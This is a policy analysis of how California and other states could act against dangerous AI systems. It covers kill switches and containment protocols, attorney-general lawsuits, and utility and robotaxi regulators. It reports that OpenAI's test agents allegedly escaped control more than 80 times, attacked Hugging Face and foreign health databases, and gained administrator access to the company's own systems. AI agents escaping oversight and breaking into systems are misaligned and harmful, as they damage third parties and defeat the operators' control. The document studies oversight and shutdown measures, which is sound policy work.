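Newsom rejected a mandatory off switch when he vetoed SB 1047, and the expert report he then commissioned did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. He changed his position after the summer's hacking incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) also points to a September warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, and to calls for a slowdown from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders.

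Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September, but it did not shut anything down. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) proclaims no emergency and tells no company to do anything. It gave the Government Operations Agency, working with Cal OES, until 16 November to advise on changes to state law, including whether they were technically feasible. The agency had to consider at least four:

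- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would test on an ongoing basis
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two laws that Newsom had recently signed. By 1 May 2027, the agency must publish criteria for organisations seeking state approval to check AI models for safety, and by 1 December 2027 it must set up a registry of AI auditors. Outside verification of an off switch would depend on these organisations, so the state could not rely on it before some time in 2027.

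### The November report

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The report goes further than the September order. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.

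Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incidents and prepare containment protocols, which are procedures for shutting down their own models. Outsiders would verify that the protocols work. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

The containment protocols may be more valuable than the power to give the order. A governor can already tell a company to stop, but cannot make it prepare in advance a reliable way to do so. In the San Francisco example, a good protocol would list every place where the model runs and who can cut off each copy, and it would include the cloud companies. An outside tester could then time a drill. Without a protocol, the company might spend the first afternoon working out which of its partners had copies.

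Wider reporting matters too, because a governor cannot order a halt to something nobody has reported.

The most disputed proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The report proposes giving the state standby authority to cap automated AI research once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but does not recommend a cap now. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign website, calls for an immediate cap because the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act.

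The campaign has a point about timing. If officials must prove a risk of catastrophe before they can act, they depend on evidence the company holds, which is much the same weakness as in SB 53's test for deception. But a fixed cap on automated research would need a definition that inspectors could check, and a bad one could forbid ordinary programming help or miss the experiments that matter. Companies could also move the work to another state. A sensible first step would be to require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, which would give the state a basis for a cap.

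### What needs legislation

Nearly all of the report's proposals need new laws. Newsom cannot use an executive order to rewrite SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident or to permanently require companies to have their models tested. But his agencies can write procedures, approve testing organisations under the law he has already signed, and rehearse an emergency order under the 1970 act.

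Newsom had not called a special session by early December. He told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November that he would love to hold one but added, "I need a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). California's constitution lets a governor summon the Legislature without its leaders' agreement, but it does not require lawmakers to pass anything.

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. The new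 Legislature takes office on 7 December, so any decision on a special session will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January.

Becerra called the report a starting point and said he wanted "real shutdown authority" in law. He has promised to move quickly on legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). How soon a law takes effect also depends on the kind of bill. A law passed in a regular session normally takes effect the following January, and one passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. Only an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, can take effect immediately.

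### Objections to a shutdown power

A governor could easily shut down the wrong model, or shut one down for no reason, because the evidence in the first hours of an incident is often poor, as Illinois's false alarm about Russian hackers showed in 2011. A company that feared a shutdown might also become slower to report trouble. The second problem is more serious, because the state relies on developers to report incidents.

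The state can reduce both risks by starting with a narrower order than a full shutdown. It could first order a company to pause a test, cut its agents' internet access or stop a training run, and order it to suspend the public service only if that failed. An order to pause OpenAI's hacking tests after the alarm in June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers would probably not have noticed the pause.

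Some customers could not safely lose the model at all. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' records, or a county to sort emergency calls, and a sudden stop could hurt people the escaped agents had not affected. Newsom's stay-at-home order of March 2020 addressed a similar problem by exempting workers in critical industries. A shutdown order could likewise let hospitals keep a restricted version, without internet access or the ability to act on other systems, or move them to an older model.

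Exempting critical customers such as hospitals from a shutdown works only if the developer knows who they are. Many buy access through a cloud company or as part of another firm's software, so the developer may never have heard of them. The containment protocols should include a list of critical users, and those users should have a way to work without the model for a few days. An exemption would also be dangerous if the hospital's own copy of the model was the one misbehaving.

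Federal orders could conflict with the governor's. The Pentagon might be using the same model, and a state cannot directly regulate federal operations. California could avoid most of that conflict by exempting federal users. If the president validly ordered the company to keep the model running, the federal order would prevail. One possible basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government give its own orders priority. The governor's office should therefore contact federal officials before signing, but it should not have to wait for an answer while people are in danger. A state order makes most sense as a stopgap for the hours or days before federal agencies take over.

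A governor could also abuse this power by threatening to shut down a chatbot that criticised him, or by punishing a company that had funded his opponent. The 1970 act offers limited protection, because the Legislature would have to organise a vote to end the emergency and a court case takes time. A new law could require written findings about the harm, let a judge review them within a day or two, and make the order expire after a week unless the judge extended it. A week gives engineers enough time to find out whether a model is still running somewhere it should not be, and a company could survive a mistaken shutdown of that length.

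## How fast can state attorneys general act against a dangerous AI system?

A state attorney general can send a company a written demand within days and ask a judge for an emergency order within a day or two of having the evidence. A full lawsuit takes months to prepare and often years to finish. After Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July 2026, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within 18 days, but California took 123 days to sue. An attorney general, unlike a governor, can act without an emergency, but usually needs a court to force a company to comply.

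### From a warning letter to a court order

| Tool | What it does | Usual time | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Asks a company to keep evidence or change its conduct | Days | 15 states to OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Cease-and-desist demand | Tells a company to stop a practice or risk a lawsuit | Days | California to xAI, January 2026 |
| Subpoena | Compels documents and answers | Weeks, or months if the company resists | Alabama to OpenAI, August 2026 |
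| Temporary restraining order | Makes a company stop at once, until a fuller hearing | One or two days | – |
| Lawsuit | Can bring a lasting injunction, penalties and repayments | Months to file, often years to finish | California against OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Settlement | Sets new duties, sometimes with an outside monitor | Months or years | OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025 |

The August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states combined the first two tools. The attorneys general listed 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to preserve, including any notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves. They also asked the company to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were safe to run. OpenAI was free to refuse to stop the tests, but ignoring the preservation request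 would have been riskier because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence after such a warning.

A subpoena does have legal force. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued on 20 August, gave OpenAI 25 days to respond to 16 requests. OpenAI had to name everyone involved in the tests and every system the agents had touched, describe its safety measures, and produce its documents on any other break-ins. Someone at the company also had to swear that the answers were complete. Cal OES can require far less in an SB 53 report. But if a company answers a subpoena only in part, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it.

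Only a temporary restraining order could force a company to stop a dangerous system within a day or two. In California, the state's lawyers normally have to notify the company by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, though the court can waive this in an urgent case. If the judge grants the order, a fuller hearing has to follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court.

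The difficulty is getting evidence quickly. The state's lawyers would have to tell the judge, under oath, which system was dangerous and what the company should switch off, but in the first hours only the company may know. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have said publicly whom to sue until the 21st, at least five days after the attack ended.

Settlements can last longer and be more detailed than emergency orders, but they are slow to negotiate. California Attorney General Rob Bonta spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring plan and negotiating over it. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced that he had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than nine months later.

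### Why no AI law is needed

Every state has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators wrote these laws broadly because they couldn't foresee every way a business might cheat or endanger customers. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so an AI company can break it by misleading people about the safety of its product.

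Unlike private plaintiffs, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. That requirement may be a problem for four nonprofit groups that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same statute as Bonta does.

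States can also use public nuisance law, which traditionally dealt with polluted rivers and blocked roads. A nuisance is public if it harms or obstructs a considerable number of people at once, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. Courts disagree about how broadly the law applies. A group of California counties and cities took 19 years to win $305 million from paint companies over lead in old houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product.

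The Oklahoma decision might not be an obstacle to a state suing over an AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers, because such an agent is more like a factory leaking into a river than a drug sold in a pharmacy. The state would still have to show that the danger reaches many people, and the known victims so far are mostly organisations.

### California v. OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list SB 53 on its title page. The state has yet to prove the allegations below.

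Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and lacked adequate safeguards, despite assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and ignored or missed weeks of signs that agents had got out. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government health databases, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

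California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It isn't clear how serious most of these cases were. The number still matters legally, because a judge is unlikely to grant an injunction against something that happened once and won't happen again.

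The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI says it has been open, and in a statement to CNBC it pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. That complaint is reasonable, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too, but it is a weaker defence against the deception claim, which depends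 on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to remove the alleged nuisance, the return of money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the most it could impose on the two defendants would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That would barely affect OpenAI, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements that reached the public. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh, mostly because the company had distributed so many misleading documents. The injunction probably matters more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it runs and monitors its tests.

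### Two days for Grok, 123 for OpenAI

California acted much faster in January 2026, when people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Bonta announced an investigation on Wednesday 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that Friday, according to Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reported that he gave the company five days to respond.

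Anyone could see the images, so Bonta didn't need a subpoena to find out what was happening. Some of the conduct was also plainly illegal, because sexual images of children are a crime and California's new law on deepfake pornography had taken effect two weeks earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, the important evidence was in OpenAI's logs, and no law clearly banned what the company had done.

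The letter's effect is harder to judge than its speed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that xAI had already taken some steps in the days before Bonta wrote, and that he thanked the company for them. On 23 November, more than ten months after the letter, Oregon and Virginia sued several Musk companies under state consumer laws. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, Musk's AI business, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that it reports offenders to the police.

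Filing a lawsuit takes much more work than sending a letter, so comparing the 123 days directly with the two days for Grok would be unfair. A closer comparison for the Grok letter is the August letter to OpenAI, which came 18 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 13 days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

### How states work together

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced subpoenas in April 2026 and sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. He alleges that they knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). His office's criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University was still open when he sued (The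 Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases.

Eleven days later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In such coalitions, a few offices usually do most of the work and share what they learn with the rest under confidentiality agreements. The company deals with one set of questions, and a state with few lawyers gets evidence it could not have collected alone. New York and Colorado are among the states leading this coalition, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

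On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. All eight complaints refer to runaway agents to some degree, but only Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of them.

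Six of these eight states had also signed the August letter. All 15 signatories were Republicans, but the attorneys general of California, New York and Colorado are Democrats, so the interest in OpenAI spans both parties.

With Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. If one judge rejects them, the other cases can still go ahead. But OpenAI could face conflicting orders in Iowa and Florida, even though a model runs the same way everywhere. A final ruling in any of the cases may also take years. A coalition of states can avoid these problems by settling together on one set of duties.

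### Has California enforced SB 53?

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in September, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

Its argument concerns the rule that a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

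OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and described the new one as explaining how its practices fit legal requirements. But the older framework has no rating for loss of control, the danger that had just materialised. OpenAI might still argue that it made the ratings privately, so a court would have to examine exactly what the company had promised to publish.

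If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $3 million, and only the attorney general could sue for it. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to change its conduct. That may help explain why Bonta chose the older law, though he could still bring an SB 53 case. According to Headwaters Wire, he already alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, which is close to an SB 53 claim.

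### Do lawsuits help during an emergency?

Attorneys general can demand information that no emergency office can, and they can ask a court to stop a company from repeating a dangerous practice. In 2026, however, they acted only after someone had published evidence of harm. The law allows them to act on a threat alone, but they would first need to know about it.

Attorneys general also have few staff who can read an AI company's logs. Even California's budget proposed only eight Department of Justice positions for SB 53, and a subpoena for "all documents" could return more than a staff that size could review. Attorneys general could hire outside specialists, and a coalition could share the cost, but they would need to sign the contracts before an incident.

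A more serious problem is that a lawsuit can make a company less willing to talk. During an incident, an emergency manager wants an engineer to say what the model is doing, even if that means guessing, but the company's lawyers will want the engineer to say nothing that could end up in court. In California and Illinois, the company's incident report can also reach the attorney general. In its subpoena, Alabama also asks OpenAI to name each employee who raised a concern about the safety of the company's tests. This is a good way to find witnesses, but it might discourage employees from putting future concerns in writing.

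OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of 80 lost agents, and Bonta then used it against the company. Another developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count how many agents the developer has lost.

One argument is that companies disclose such incidents because they fear being sued, and that without a threat of penalties they could choose not to mention an awkward one. The public might never have learned about the 80 cases without Bonta's investigation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September, when several states were investigating, OpenAI had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations that its agents might have affected.

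The record only partly supports this reply. OpenAI published its technical report in August, before Bonta served California's subpoena, and announced a pause in training its most capable models five days before the subpoena. Publicity and pressure from its own staff may have mattered as much as the law. If Bonta's account is right, his subpoenas produced little new information. The threat of a lawsuit seems more likely to make a company admit that something happened than explain how it happened.

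States could keep the threat of legal action without losing the engineers' help. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator can still investigate using other evidence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A state could likewise bar its attorney general from using what engineers tell the emergency office in the first few days of an incident as evidence against their company. The attorney general could still subpoena logs and earlier emails, and a company that lied or withheld a warning would lose the protection.

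The attorney general could still act on the first day by sending the company a letter telling it to preserve its logs. The letter takes an hour to write and doesn't have to accuse anyone. If the emergency office then reports that the company won't stop a dangerous test, the same lawyers can go before a judge the next morning.

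## Who acts when AI fails in power, water, telephone or robotaxi services?

If an AI system disrupts a local power, gas or water company, the state's utility commission can usually order the company to fix the service and can fine it. If the failure spreads to the interstate grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also has authority. The agencies that license robotaxis also oversee them. In California, these are the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Neither state utility commissions nor FERC directly regulates a company that only supplies a utility's AI model.

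### What states and Washington control

State utility commissions set prices and service standards for privately owned utilities. They also investigate outages and can order a company to repair equipment or change an unsafe practice. Cities and customer cooperatives own many other utilities, and commissions often have little authority over those.

FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, it also approves mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which the nonprofit North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces. The section excludes local distribution lines and lets states protect the reliability of their own electric service, as long as they don't contradict a federal standard.

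| Service | State regulator | Federal regulator | What the state could do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local power lines | Utility commission | Usually none | Order the utility to switch off a faulty AI tool |
| High-voltage grid | Utility commission, within federal standards | FERC, with NERC | Give the same order to utilities in the state |
| Water | Utility commission for private companies, drinking water agency for safety | Environmental Protection Agency | Order manual treatment or warn people not to drink the water |
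| Telephone | Utility commission, mainly for local landlines | Federal Communications Commission | Order a landline company to restore service, where state law still allows it |
| Robotaxis in California | DMV and CPUC | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Suspend the company's permits |

### From one street to the regional grid

Suppose a utility uses an AI tool to reroute power around damaged lines. After an update, the tool wrongly opens the switch on one feeder, a power line that runs from a substation to nearby streets. Two thousand homes lose power until staff close the switch by hand. The state commission can investigate and order the utility to stop using the tool. FERC has no role, because a feeder is part of local distribution.

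Now suppose the tool opens the switches on 400 feeders within seconds, and each one carries 4 megawatts (MW). The grid suddenly loses:

400 × 4 MW = 1,600 MW of demand

Power stations are then producing more than customers are using, so voltage and frequency rise far beyond the utility's area. Staff at the regional grid operator have to cut generation within minutes and can't wait for a regulator. Afterwards, FERC and NERC can investigate whether anyone broke a reliability standard, while the state commission investigates the blackout. The commission's order to switch off the tool is still the most direct remedy, because the switches are on local lines.

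### Data centres that disconnect together

The grid has already lost about that much demand at once, though AI software did not cause it. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia disturbed the voltage, and data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. The data centres' protection systems, not the utility's equipment, disconnected the load, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. Voltage rose to 7% above normal. NERC considers a loss of that size comparable to a large nuclear plant suddenly changing its output.

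A similar event followed on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service. PJM, which operates the grid from Washington to Chicago, reported that data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. Demand across PJM's grid fell by nearly 4%. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights.

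The line's protection had worked properly, so the data centres did not need to disconnect from the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said they were "too sensitive" to changes in voltage.

NERC had warned grid companies beforehand. After an earlier alert, it found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which listed seven essential actions. These included testing data centres before they start operating, recording how they behave during faults, and making sure control rooms can talk to data centre staff. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice. It addressed the alert to grid companies, not to data centre owners.

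FERC demanded binding rules on 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file the first mandatory standards. The October draft covers computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). But PJM doesn't expect the most important rule until 2027, which would require "ride-through", meaning that a data centre must stay connected during a brief disturbance.

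Some grid operators are moving sooner. The main Texas operator has ride-through requirements and uses detailed computer models to check that data centres can meet them, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would cover existing sites that grow to 50 MW or more, but puts projects under way before 1 November 2026 in a separate transition group. PJM and NERC each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

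A state could also act before the federal standards take effect. Virginia's commission regulates Dominion Energy, which serves the area of the July event, and could probably make ride-through a condition of service for large customers. State regulators defend this kind of authority. In November 2025, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC) passed a resolution reminding FERC to respect state control of local power systems, according to OK Energy Today's *Utility commissioners caution FERC over data center growth* (2025).

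In June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers such as data centres. Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* notes that these orders do not bind utilities outside the regional grids and that state rules still affect how a data centre connects and what it pays. But a fault in Virginia can disturb the voltage in Chicago, so a federal minimum for ride-through (staying connected during a voltage disturbance) makes more sense than fifty separate state rules.

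If a company stopped a dangerous model by abruptly shutting down servers that use a gigawatt of power, the grid could react much as it did in Virginia. A governor's office that orders a shutdown should call the grid operator first, and the company should reduce its power use over several minutes unless the model is causing harm that must be stopped immediately.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet because it had not detected that she was trapped underneath, NBC Bay Area reported.

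A CPUC employee asked Cruise for information and video on 5 October. In a sworn declaration, the employee said Cruise replied on 19 October with a video showing that the car had kept driving after the collision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* attributes the suspension to Cruise's failure to cooperate with the investigation. The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later.

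The utilities commission pursued the missing information separately. The CPUC ordered Cruise to a hearing in February 2024 over its incomplete answers and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a later ruling, the CPUC asked why the company should not pay the daily fine for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details:

15 × $7,500 = $112,500

Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission approved the settlement in June 2024. The fine was the largest available, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also promised to send collision reports to the commission and the federal road safety agency. Its permit to carry passengers remained suspended. The fine was trivial for General Motors, but the suspension halted Cruise's business in its most important city. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

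### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, stopped at crossings and in traffic lanes. Fortune (2025) reported that some blocked the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service that evening.

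Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But so many cars requested help at once that the remote staff fell behind.

The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune described the whole city fleet as "hundreds", so the SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

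By 23 December, a state regulator was looking into the stalls, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo promised a software update to help its cars handle power cuts better. San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, where Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote operator handled. The supervisors could do little about that, because only the state licenses robotaxis in California.

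### Why a permit is the quickest off switch

An agency that issues permits can stop a service by withdrawing the one a company needs to operate. The DMV could withdraw Cruise's permits without first persuading a judge, as an attorney general would have to, or waiting for a danger serious enough to justify a governor's emergency order. It also did not have to find the fault in Cruise's software. Cruise then had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return.

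Even so, the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits. The agency can decide in an afternoon, but it needs evidence, and Cruise held the best evidence. If permits required companies to hand over complete video within a day of any serious injury, the DMV could act much faster.

An agency that suspends a robotaxi service also has to consider what happens to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. The agency should therefore tell the company to return the cars to their depots, and the company should have enough drivers to fetch those that can't move.

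A state can rarely stop other AI systems by suspending a permit. SB 53 does not require developers to get a permit before running a model, so California has none to suspend. An electric company needs the state's permission to operate, but no commission would suspend it over a bad AI tool, because that would cut off a city's power. The commission would have to order the company to stop using the tool, and the company would need staff who could do the work without it.

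### How utilities use AI

Utilities have adopted some AI tools for planning. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power company, is working with Google on forecasts of weather and electricity demand, and also plans to use AI in its finances, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists Portland General Electric's investment in AI that could help it connect data centres sooner.

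A bad forecast could leave a utility short of power on a hot evening, but staff would usually have hours to notice. If an AI tool can open switches by itself, they may have only seconds. Regulators should therefore start by asking each utility which of its AI tools can act without a person's approval.

Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announced a docket, or official case file, on AI more generally on 24 March. Márquez Peterson asked power, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI in forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and planned a workshop by the end of the year. The inquiry is mostly about efficiency and reliability and sets no rules.

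New York's regulators sound more worried. In September 2026, in connection with an audit of utilities' use of AI, they warned that relying more on AI to manage them creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

Water companies may have the most trouble checking their own systems, because many are small. In September, CISA dropped six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators, which leaves water companies with less outside help. NARUC passed a resolution on improving water utilities' cybersecurity two months later, but state utility commissions have no authority over most of the city-owned systems that supply much of the country.

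### One faulty model, ten investigations

Suppose utilities in ten states buy the same AI tool for switching power lines, and its supplier sends all of them a faulty update. Each state's utility commission could open its own proceeding and question its own utility, but the utility may not know how the model works, and its contract may forbid it to share the supplier's documents. The supplier would get ten sets of questions and might answer few of them. The first commission to find the fault would have no general duty to tell the other nine.

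California's reporting law would probably not help either. The tool might not be a frontier model, and most blackouts would fall below the reporting threshold anyway.

FERC has a similar problem. Since 2020, a NERC standard has required power companies to manage the cybersecurity risks of what they buy, but it doesn't bind their suppliers. The federal road safety agency, by contrast, can deal directly with car manufacturers. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, which covered its fleet in every state at once. No agency can order a similar recall of a utility's AI tool.

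NARUC has so far responded by supporting common tests. A resolution dated 11 November 2026 in NARUC's *Current List of Resolutions* commends SAFERai.power, a project of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI announced the project in August with more than 25 founding members, according to the American Public Power Association. Under EPRI's *SAFERai*, utilities would judge an AI tool by what it is for, how much it can do without a person, and what would happen if it failed. EPRI is also developing free assessment tools and standard forms for evidence that utilities could show regulators.

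T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a project to evaluate AI tools before utilities use them in critical work. The project could spare commissions from each writing their own questionnaire, but it does not settle who would investigate if a tool passed the evaluation and later received a bad update.

Commissions can put pressure on suppliers through the utilities' contracts. A private utility needs its commission's approval to pass costs on to customers. The commission could refuse to approve the cost of an AI tool unless the supplier agreed to keep logs, report faults to all its own customers and provide a way to turn the tool off. A supplier would probably offer the same terms everywhere if a few large states insisted on them.

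The commissions could also agree in advance that one of them would question the supplier and share the answers, as attorneys general do when they investigate a company together. On the Monday of the faulty update, that lead commission would first tell the other nine states which version to switch off. Each commission could still hold its own proceedings later, which would have some value because one may notice what another missed and each utility may have used the tool differently.

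## Can 911 centres cope with a surge of AI-made hoaxes?

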